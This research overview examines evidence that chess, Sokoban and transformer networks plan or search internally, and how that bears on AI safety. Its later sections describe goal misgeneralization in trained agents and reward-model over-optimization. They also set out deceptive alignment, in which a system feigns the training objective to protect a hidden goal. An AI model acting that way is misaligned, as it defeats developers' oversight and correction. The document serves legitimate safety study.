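Other pathways look more like a check of which pieces attack and defend a square, which doesn't require calculating a long line of play. In the mate in one that BT4 missed, the white queen captures a pawn on h7 with support from a bishop on d3. Three features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, encode that the bishop controls h7. Suppressing all three cut the winning move's probability from 28.8% to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the team activated it on h7, which no enemy rook defended, the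 network treated the pawn as defended and valued the capture less, so the winning move's probability fell to 9.3%.

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the two most probable moves in many positions. They listed the 100 most influential features for each move, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Positions | Shared features |
|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
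| One clear favourite | 1.63% |
| Two moves with similar probabilities | 8.39% |
| Both moves by the same piece | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

In positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. Effects within a pathway were also larger than effects between pathways in the other groups of positions. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves. The network's design encourages this separation, because each move's score comes from its own pair of squares. A clear favourite also leaves little to compare, so the 1.8% figure may understate how much the pathways interact in difficult choices. The replacement layers are approximate, however, and some miss over a third of the variation in the original activations.

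### Patterns, one line or several?

The network could produce these results by recognising tactical patterns, following a line of play, or comparing several lines. Patterns alone could explain some of the results. If the network had learned to recognise a knight check on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4, it would need information from h4, and patching that square would disrupt the pattern. Many of the features that Lin and colleagues found correspond to familiar tactics, such as a check that forces the loss of a rook or queen.

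Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found another sign that the type of tactic matters. Litman switched off each of the 128 attention heads in Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes a playing strength as input. The heads were switched off one at a time, at strengths from 700 to 2500 Elo. At higher strengths, the heads that mattered were in deeper layers on average.

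This shift was not clearly larger for longer mates, as it should have been if the deeper layers mainly served to look further ahead. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For knight forks that attack the king and queen, it was 0.51. The average depth of a computation is only an indirect sign of look-ahead, and Maia-3 has a different training goal from Leela's. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that stronger play comes from calculating further.

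Some of the Leela results are harder to explain by patterns that each cover a whole combination. Such patterns would not require a head that works the same way at different depths, or heads that become important only when a particular kind of piece will arrive on a square. A network could develop these properties by chaining short patterns together, with each result feeding into the next, but that would itself be a way of looking ahead. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction matters less for look-ahead as defined here, because it is well established that in many tactical puzzles the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one.

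The evidence for internal search is weaker than the evidence for look-ahead. In Cruz's 609 positions, the network follows at least two lines of play, but it only needs to compare move scores at the end. The weak links between pathways in BT4 also suggest that the network evaluates moves mostly in parallel.

The forgotten puzzles are evidence that the network does not reliably compare outcomes internally. Besides move probabilities, the network estimates the chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues found that this estimate was higher after the right move than after the network's chosen move in 97.0% of cases. A one-move search using these estimates would therefore usually prefer the right move to the one the network plays. Yet the estimate averages only 21.6% before the move, compared with 75.6% after the right move. A single forward pass therefore does not fully use information that the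 network can extract one move later. The network might still make rougher comparisons in these positions, or reliable ones in others.

The evidence is also incomplete on the opponent's replies. A search must check that a plan works against the best defence, but the filters kept puzzles in which the reply was easy to predict. When the reply landed on a square not shared with the other moves, patching that square had no strong effect. Probes did find information about the opponent's moves, so the network may use it in a way that patching misses. Jenner and colleagues also suggest that patching out the best defence may have little effect because the solver's first move looks just as good without it. Puzzles with two plausible defences, only one of which refutes the first move, would better test whether the network compares replies.

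## What does a network gain when it can compute for longer before acting?

A forward pass has as many serial steps as the network has layers, however hard the problem is. Suppose a network for the nine-square maze has two layers that each perform one round of value iteration. After one pass, it has computed the distance to the exit from squares 5, 6 and 9, which doesn't help it choose a move from square 1. If it keeps these distances and runs the same two layers again, it also computes the distances from squares 1, 2, 7 and 8, and can move to square 2.

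A network can compute for longer by repeating its layers on the same input, by carrying its activations over to the next time step, or by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. Researchers have studied the first two most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

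### A Sokoban player trained without a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes. The networks learned from rewards, with no planner to imitate. The best design, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers that keep a set of numbers for every square of the board and update them from the neighbouring squares. The network runs through these layers three times before each move, making nine layer updates in sequence, and carries its activations over to the next move.

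| Network | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| Deep network without recurrence (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid of activations | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, with a small search tree built in | 1% | 57% |
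| VIN, with value iteration built in | 12% | 56% |

The three networks with built-in planning did worse than ordinary deep networks, but such structure can help when it suits the problem. On a simple navigation task, VIN solved 80% of mazes after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3). After ten million steps, DRC(3,3) was slightly ahead.

Guez and colleagues tested whether extra computation helps by preventing the trained agent from moving for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept running. This improved the agent's results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but it did not help a simpler recurrent network. They regard such a benefit as one sign of planning. It does not establish that the network searches, because a procedure that never compares routes, such as blocking off a maze's dead ends one by one, also needs time to finish.

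A search program still solved more of the hardest levels. A larger recurrent network, which had nine layers and ran once per move, solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of testing. Levin Tree Search, guided by a much smaller network, solved 94% but took 10 hours.

### Pacing up and down

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) network, which sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. They found that most of these cycles give the network time to compute. A six-step delay loses 0.6 points, while solving the level earns 10, so the delay is worthwhile if it prevents a mistake that makes the level unsolvable.

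Most cycles begin in the first five steps of a level. When the team forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about 75% of these early cycles disappeared. When they instead replaced each cycle with a wait of the same length, the agent then followed its original route for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and the agent used it in place of many of the cycles.

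Computing for longer before acting helped because the agent otherwise acted too soon. Six extra steps of computation raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that it solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it acted immediately. The benefit declined slightly beyond 16 extra steps.

### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the activations of a DRC(3,3) network that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They trained a linear probe on the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another probe predicted which side the agent would next enter the square from. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board.

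Across the whole board, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. When the team held the agent still for five steps, the network ran through its layers 15 more times, and the predicted routes came steadily closer to what the agent later did. In some levels, the probes showed the network switching from an obvious but impossible route to a longer one that worked.

A network can compute a solution without playing it, as Sandmann and colleagues found in chess. To test whether the plan controls the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues edited it. If $g$ holds a square's 32 numbers, the probe's score for direction $k$ is $w_k \cdot g$, apart from a constant, where $w_k$ is a learned list of weights. Replacing $g$ with

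$$g' = g + w_k$$

raises that score by $|w_k|^2$. The team built levels with a short route and a long one, marked the short route as unused and added the direction that begins the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent took the long route | Same edit with random weights | Agent pushed a box the long way | Same edit with random weights |
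|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and purpose-built. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that editing the box plan changed the agent's next move as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they tried every alternative direction and counted the best result, excluding pushes that would obviously have trapped the box.

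Bush and colleagues also found a plan in a network without recurrence. The network had 24 blocks of layers. Its predictions of box movements improved up to about the tenth block, and its predictions of the agent's movements improved up to about the sixteenth. It seems to plan for the boxes first and then work out where the agent has to walk. A single pass through a deep enough network can therefore contain a gradually improving plan, although the plan was still wrong at the tenth block in two of the four levels the team illustrated.

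### How the network builds a route

The probes show what the network plans, but not how it forms the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights. The three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the team calls path channels, the numbers represent future movements. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will later be pushed right.

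The team tested this by erasing the information the channels stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

#### Extending a route

The network builds a route from both ends. Some weights respond to a box and mark the first pushes away from it, while others respond to a target and mark the last pushes towards it. Further weights copy each mark to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.

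In a hypothetical corridor of six squares, a box is on square 1 and a target is on square 6. The network first marks "push right" on squares 1 and 5. One round of copying adds squares 2 and 4, and a second adds square 3, which completes the route. If the network started only from the box, it would need four rounds.

Separate weights allow a route to turn, but they are weaker than those that extend it in a straight line, so the network tends to continue a route straight ahead until something blocks it. At walls and targets, other weights add negative numbers that stop the route.

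Short-term channels hold movements up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels hold those about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The second push stays in a long-term channel until the first is over, then moves to a short-term one.

#### Dropping a route that fails

The weights that extend a route can also remove it. When a route runs into a wall, the negative number there spreads back along the squares that led to the wall, as positive numbers spread before. This weakens the marks on the failed branch, and another branch can replace it.

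The team followed this process on a 20×20 level. The route back from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the straight-line weights are stronger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. The negative numbers then spread back towards the junction, and the other branch grew and eventually joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the second wall positive, the network didn't backtrack and its planned route went through the wall.

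They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a square with a negative number. Making the number positive stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative numbers in those channels have other uses, such as choosing between two open routes.

#### Choosing between routes

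In one level, a box could reach its target by going right and then down, or down and then right, and the network at first represented both routes. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon eliminated the other. When the team cut the connections between the two channels, both routes remained.

The strength of a route is only a rough measure of its quality. The network usually chooses the shorter route because it connects first. In a test designed to separate length from speed, the network started with two nearly complete routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, which reached the target with higher activation.

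The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The team found no representation of each plan's value, and the benefit of extra time did not correlate with the number of positions that A* had to examine. According to the later study, the numbers that mark a route also serve as its score, which may explain why the team could not find a separate value with a probe. The lack of correlation shows only that the network does not work like A*, which explores from one end.

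The account still does not explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. But Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and the same kind of route-extending weights in four other networks they trained separately.

### When more time does not help

Extra steps help only if the network can preserve its intermediate results. The 2024 study tested the network on zigzag corridors. The network had been trained on 10×10 boards, so the study replaced its output stage to let it handle larger ones. It solved corridors on boards up to 15×15 but failed on all larger boards, however many extra steps it was given.

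The later study found that the marks faded as the route grew longer. During training, boxes and targets had never been far enough apart for this to matter. Multiplying the weights that maintain the activations by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25×25. Larger factors allowed even longer routes, but could also make the activations chaotic and leave the plan stuck in a loop. The learned weights therefore limited the route length, even though the recurrent network could run for any number of steps.

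A network can also continue a computation across several decisions in the same problem if it carries activations from one to the next. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, give the example of an agent that refines its plan while walking down a corridor. They trained Sokoban networks that made one pass per move, with and without this kind of memory, and kept the amount of computation per move about the same. With the smallest budget, four layers worked best for networks with memory and eight for those without. The best network with memory also earned more reward. With the largest budget, networks without memory were still improving at 16 layers.

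A two-layer network with memory began with a less complete plan than a four-layer one, but it caught up within a few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. Catching up this way would not work if the first move were the difficult one, or if every move were an unrelated problem.

### Deciding how long to compute

The DRC network runs its layers a fixed number of times per move, so its agent has to walk in circles to gain time. Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, present a transformer that can run the same block of layers for longer on difficult states. After each loop $\ell$, it computes probabilities $p_\ell$ for the possible actions, and it stops once they have almost stopped changing:

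$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\ell-1} \,\|\, p_\ell) < \tau$$

Suppose there are two actions and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.001. If one loop raises the first action's probability from 0.70 to 0.88, the divergence is 0.11 and the network continues. If the next loop raises the probability to 0.89, the divergence is 0.0005 and the network acts. The rule detects that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

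Rusch and colleagues prove that stopping early can reduce computation by an arbitrarily large factor. They construct a series of one-move problems in which the state is a string of $n + 1$ bits and only a few states are hard. A policy that can stop early plays perfectly with at most $cn + 1$ steps on average, for some constant $c$. For large enough $n$, any perfect policy that takes the same time on every state needs more than $n^2$ steps, if both policies have to fit within the same limit on program length. If $c$ were 10 and $n$ were 1,000, the fixed-time policy would need at least about 100 times as many steps. The saving depends on hard states being rare, because a policy that met only hard states would gain nothing by stopping early.

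In Sokoban, the looped network solved about twice as many levels as an ordinary transformer with 16 times as many weights. On 20 control tasks, most of them presumably less dependent on planning, the two had the same average performance. In the Sokoban levels it solved, the looped network used more loops when more pushes remained. Probes also predicted future pushes more accurately after each loop. This suggests that the network develops a plan, but probes alone cannot show whether it compares several plans.

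Researchers are applying the same idea to language models and puzzle solvers. Rusch and colleagues cite two looped designs, Hierarchical Reasoning Models and Tiny Recursive Models, that beat much larger reasoning models on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles with less than 0.01% as many weights. Such models reason in hidden states, without writing text between loops.

### Finding a path one layer at a time

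A fixed number of layers can be enough when the path is short. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a given goal, with the tree's connections listed in random order. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

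Suppose the root A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G. A search from the root for F may try B before C. But every point except the root has exactly one parent, so one can step back from F to C and then to A without making any choices, and read the path in reverse. The trained transformer does the same. Its first layer gathers the connections, and each later layer climbs one of them.

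A network with $L$ layers can climb $L - 1$ connections in the tree, or five with six layers. For longer paths, it also climbs from other points at the same time and uses the resulting pieces of path to find the next step. If these pieces don't reach far enough, it makes an informed guess. This backward chaining is look-ahead rather than search, because each point in a tree has at most one predecessor and the network follows the only possible path. In a general graph, where a point can have several predecessors, the same method would have to handle alternative paths.

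A transformer can write out the path instead of using more layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies single-layer transformers on the same kind of problem. The model writes the path from the goal to the root, detects that it has reached the root, and then writes the path in reverse. A longer path requires more text but no additional layers.

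### Search written out as text

A language model runs a forward pass for each token it writes, so a 30-layer model that writes 200 tokens before answering can apply 6,000 layers in sequence. Later passes can also read stored activations from earlier ones, but only the text returns to the first layer. A looped network can feed back much richer activations, though it has to learn to keep them useful over many loops.

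A search program can supply examples of what to write. In the nine-square maze, A* gives each square a total: the steps taken to reach it plus a lower limit on the steps that remain, which is the distance to the exit ignoring walls. It always examines the square with the lowest total next, and here it breaks ties by choosing the newest square.

| Square examined | Squares added, with steps taken + steps remaining |
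|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1 + 1 = 2), 4 (1 + 3 = 4) |
| 2 | 5 (2 + 2 = 4) |
| 5 | 6 (3 + 1 = 4) |
| 6 | 3 (4 + 0 = 4), 9 (4 + 2 = 6) |
| 3 | Exit reached |

A transformer trained to continue such records learns to produce the search as well as the route 1-2-5-6-3. Lehnert and colleagues trained Searchformer this way in 2024, on records of A* solving Sokoban levels. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, reports that they then improved on A*, so that the model solved levels with fewer search steps. In the maze, a shorter record might leave out squares 4 and 9, which A* adds but never examines. If a model can predict which squares to leave out, that learned prediction replaces part of the search.

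The survey also describes a language model with 7 billion weights that Shen and colleagues trained to alternate between acting, reflecting and exploring alternatives. It first learned the format and then improved through reinforcement learning, without copying a fixed search procedure. When Schultz and colleagues' board-game model writes out its search tree, its own text determines which moves it considers next, whereas an external MCTS program selects those moves when it uses the same model.

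### Which of these systems search?

The Sokoban network is the clearest example of internal search here. Its activations generate partial routes, remove those that fail and suppress the weaker of two that remain. Unlike standard search programs, it extends many routes at once and has no reliable measure of their length. It is still a searchless policy because no external search program runs it.

| System | Evidence that it compares options | Verdict |
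|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Sokoban network, DRC(3,3) | Competing routes suppress each other, and cutting the connections leaves both | Internal search |
| Sokoban network without recurrence | Some examples of revised plans | Look-ahead, internal search unproven |
| Looped Actor | Future pushes become easier to predict with each loop | Probably look-ahead, internal search unknown |
| Transformer that climbs a tree | Follows the only line back from the goal | Look-ahead, no search when the goal is within reach |
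| One-layer transformer that writes the path | Writes a single line and reverses it | No search |
| Searchformer | Writes down alternatives with their costs | Search in text |

The conclusion about Searchformer assumes that its answer depends on the alternatives it writes down. But a model could learn to write a plausible record of a search while choosing the route some other way. Researchers could test this by changing a cost in the record and checking whether the route changes, much as editing the activations did for the Sokoban network.

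## Does it matter for safety whether a policy searches?

AI safety researchers want to predict how a system will behave in situations its developers never tested. Beren Millidge argues that a policy reproducing the kind of answers it learned in training is easier to predict than a system that works out each answer afresh. Others reply that a policy can pursue a wrong goal effectively without searching.

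### Millidge's argument

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge calls a system a direct optimizer if it computes the best response to each new situation on the spot, as MCTS does, and an amortized optimizer if it relies on a trained function.

Policies that search respond differently to more computation than policies that don't. Suppose the exit of the nine-square maze is on square 7 and is worth 10 points, each step costs 1 point, and a programming error awards 20 points for reaching square 3. From square 1, a planner that looks two or three steps ahead finds only the exit, worth 8 points after costs, and moves to square 4. A planner that looks four steps ahead also finds square 3, worth 16 points after costs, and moves to square 2. The extra computation produces behaviour that nobody had seen before, even though the reward function is the same.

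Suppose someone trains a network on the two-step planner's moves. A larger network or longer training only makes it copy the planner more exactly, so it keeps moving to square 4. Millidge argues that extra computation generally brings an amortized optimizer closer to the distribution of solutions in its data. If dangerous actions have almost no probability in that distribution, a better model of it should be safer. The main remaining risk is that the network generalizes wrongly and gives such actions more probability than the data support.

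The data also limit what the network can do. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 on how to make AI safe. The model's training text includes no such book, only people's guesses about what one might contain, so a model that predicted the text better would produce more convincing guesses.

Millidge argues that because the error of large networks falls along smooth, known curves as they grow, developers should in theory be able to describe an amortized system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations before they deploy it. That behaviour should also stay close to what they have already seen. Millidge also concludes that developers have more control over an amortized system, because they can choose its training data as well as its reward function, while everything depends on the reward function in a very powerful direct optimizer.

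### How predictable is an amortized policy?

Several readers doubted the first conclusion because the known curves describe errors on data similar to the training data. Nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations a system might meet, so the curves don't show how quickly errors fall in those situations. For instance, nobody could tell from KataGo's strength in ordinary games that it would lose to a program that amateurs can beat. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a related point that different goals may lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior later, as with the red doors.

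Another reader pointed out that in reinforcement learning, developers spend extra computation largely on gathering more experience, which changes the data. A maze network retrained on the four-step planner's moves would also move to square 2. AlphaZero's policy network is amortized, but its training data come from searches that keep getting stronger. Removing all unwanted solutions from such data might be as hard as preventing a planner from finding them.

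Training can also produce a direct optimizer inside an amortized one. Millidge accepts this in a postscript and says it would lead people to overestimate a system's safety and underestimate how well it generalizes. He thought this would be difficult in the networks of the time, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no recurrence or support for branching. One reader called this too confident, since nobody knows what kind of network a direct optimizer requires. The recurrent Sokoban network, in which alternative routes compete in the activations, shows that training can produce internal search when the network has recurrence. The evidence for internal search in chess networks without recurrence is weaker.

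Millidge also allowed that a language model could act as an optimizer over many forward passes by storing intermediate results in the text it writes. Models that reason before answering now routinely store intermediate results this way. One reader noted that people can also build a planner that uses a language model to propose options. A system made of amortized parts may therefore be a direct optimizer.

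The distinction can still matter in practice. Developers often improve a language model's answers with a reward model, a second network that scores them. They can optimize directly, by having the language model write many answers and returning the one with the highest score, or amortize the optimization, by training the model to write high-scoring answers at the first attempt. Either method can exploit mistakes in the reward model. A reader of Millidge's post cited research in which the damage from over-optimizing grew along a differently shaped curve for each method. This supports the claim that the two kinds of optimizer behave differently, but over-optimizing did damage with both.

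### A wrong goal without a planner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that remain capable in new situations but pursue something other than what their training rewarded. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. The researchers trained ordinary feedforward networks on simple video games with randomly generated levels, then changed one feature of the levels.

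| Game | Levels in training | Levels in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end and usually ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line is the goal | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
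| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last game, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version that shows why the mistake stays hidden. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, every key is useful, so an agent that values keys for their own sake does nearly as well as one that values only chests. In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, seven keys are useless, but the same agent makes long detours to fetch them. Langosco and colleagues' agent sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys it already owned, which appeared in a corner of the screen.

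A simple rule like "go to the nearest key, and open any chest on the way" would produce much the same behavior without comparing plans. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization does not require mesa-optimization. But they did not examine whether their networks searched internally, so the experiments alone don't show that search was absent.

A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) avoids this uncertainty because its policies are decision trees, which run no search. They answer a short series of yes-or-no questions about the input, then output an action. The researchers trained one tree in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved that grid, but reading it showed that it had not learned to avoid lava and reach the goal wherever they were. This is evidence that a policy can learn a shortcut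 without search, but the video games are better evidence that a policy can pursue a wrong goal skilfully in new places.

#### Defining a goal by behaviour

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without referring to what happens inside the network. For a path $\tau$ that a policy takes, they compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

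The first is the probability of the path if the policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible reward functions $R$ weighted by how plausible each is beforehand. The second is the probability of the path averaged over policies $d$ that need not be pursuing any goal. If the policy earns little reward in the new environment but the first probability is higher on average than the second, its goal has misgeneralized.

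In a small grid, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a policy was pursuing a goal when it still went to the goal's old position after the goal moved. It gave a 7% probability of this for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck after its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

#### Two wrong goals in one agent

The CoinRun agent had a policy and a critic, a value function used to train the policy. The critic gave high values to positions near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The team then made the wall at the end passable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy ran through it in all 114 cases. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

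A planner that relied on this critic would presumably have stopped at the wall, so adding search would have replaced one wrong goal with another.

#### What later experiments found

More varied training often prevents the failure. In Langosco and colleagues' tests, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the cheese maze, though, the agent continued to rely on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

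The failure is also easy to underestimate from scores, because an agent can collect the coin without trying to. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. The standard agent ran straight past coins it had missed, and it may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

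Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether one can predict which goal an agent will pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some of them in two stages with different objects. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as

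$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Training had never rewarded consistent choices between these objects, yet the agents made them.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred the right colour to the right shape. The agent still placed some value on the first goal's features after training on a second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Swapping the order of the stages could therefore change what the agent pursued.

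Brown and Young then built a simple model of how these values change during training, and it predicted the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. This partly supports Millidge, because the misgeneralization had a regular pattern. But the model required data from many similar agents in a toy setting, and it often predicted that agents would consistently pursue something the developers had not asked for.

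### Severe misalignment without planned deception

Abram Demski takes a position between these two. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he argues that a system that searches and one that only controls are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because people have to live with the consequences, whichever algorithm produced them. If control is less dangerous, it is just an easier case to guard against.

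He also doubts that anyone could draw a useful line between policies that search and those that don't. Methods range from brute-force search to search guided by rules of thumb, then to methods that converge on the answer in a few steps, calculus, which finds a solution directly, decision trees, and finally lookup tables. Realistic policies without search would fall somewhere in the middle, compressing what they had learned into strategies that could work well in training but generalize in the wrong direction.

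Planned deception seems to need search. Evan Hubinger uses "deceptive alignment" for a system that understands its training and acts as if it shared the training objective to protect a different objective of its own. A planner could arrive at this behavior by predicting what would happen if it revealed its real objective or cooperated, then comparing the outcomes. A policy that never compares options cannot reach the decision in this way.

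Even so, Demski thinks some policies without search might become deceptive. A system could store its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two with something like a formula, as a guided missile does when it calculates its course. Training could then raise the system's score by improving its knowledge, including its knowledge of the training process, while leaving a wrong goal in place.

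Demski therefore considers whether an explicitly represented goal might be the more important property. Without one, there is little reason to expect a policy that misbehaves in one situation to misbehave in the same direction in another. The keys-and-chests agent is consistent in a simple way, but its mistakes all involve keys. A system that explicitly represented its goal and could recognize new ways of achieving it would be harder to contain.

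Richard Ngo objected that Demski's term "mesa-controller" would cover any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are completely short-sighted, such as one that answers each question without regard to later effects. He says he is not sure how to define this exclusion.

### Which kind does training favour?

Hubinger and colleagues argued that internal search generalizes well across diverse environments and compresses a complex policy into a short program. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a post based on the second section of their paper, illustrates generalization by comparing plants, whose responses had to evolve in advance, with animals that can work out what to do in surroundings their ancestors never met. It illustrates compression with chess, where one strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb, works in every position.

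The same post gives reasons training might not produce a search. Developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, which favours doing the work during training. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, so if a half-built search is no use, training may never reach a complete one. Memory makes search easier to learn because the network can keep intermediate results, while a search program outside the network reduces the need for one inside.

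Ivan Vendrov argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that the compression argument doesn't apply to present training methods. He observes that the shortest program is often extremely slow. For example, a program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order needs almost no code, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. Gradient descent instead optimizes the answers a network can produce within a fixed amount of computation, say 50 steps in sequence with a fixed number of operations in each. A network that evaluated ten candidates one after another could use only five steps on each, while one that applied good rules of thumb could use all 50 on a single answer.

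Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. The Sokoban network fits this exception, since its levels were random and it had the memory that *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* describes as helpful. Chess has many patterns to learn, and the chess networks appear to combine them with some look-ahead. Several of Vendrov's readers expected such a mixture, with learned rules making a small search efficient. John Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb, such as splitting a problem into parts, are useful for a wide range of problems, so efficiency need not count against general-purpose search.

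The argument also assumes a fixed amount of computation, which does not hold for models that reason in text. Training may favour search in their text even if a single forward pass has too little computation for it.

Vendrov suspects, though he is unsure, that a search is more likely than an equally capable controller to fail catastrophically in new situations. He adds that a short, readable program isn't necessarily predictable. For example, one such program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, repeating until the result is 1. It takes 10 steps when it starts from 26 and 111 when it starts from 27.

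#### Strategies that work everywhere

Recent research on reinforcement learning asks a broader question, which is why any trait becomes more common during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor $w$ that averages 1, and let $s$ be 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if not. The share of responses with the trait then changes by

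$$\Delta \bar{s} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s)$$

For example, suppose half of a model's answers include a check of the working, and 60% of these are right, compared with 40% of the others. If the update multiplies the probability of right answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8, the share that include a check rises from 50% to 52%, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. In a small simulated policy, traits spread when they were positively correlated with reward and declined when they were negatively correlated with it, closely matching the equation.

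Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a more detailed framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. As a rough illustration, if all 1,000 training updates come from one environment, a trick that works only there can benefit from all of them. If the updates are spread across 100 environments, each local trick gets about ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 1,000. The toy model in the mesa-optimization paper similarly divides the effort spent on tuning by the number of environments.

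But this prediction applies to any strategy that works in many places, not only to search. Checking one's work is another such strategy, and it need not involve comparing plans. The framework therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between Vendrov and *Risks from Learned Optimization*. It also complicates the lesson from CoinRun, where variety helped because only the intended goal worked in every level. If an unintended strategy also works everywhere, variety may strengthen it.

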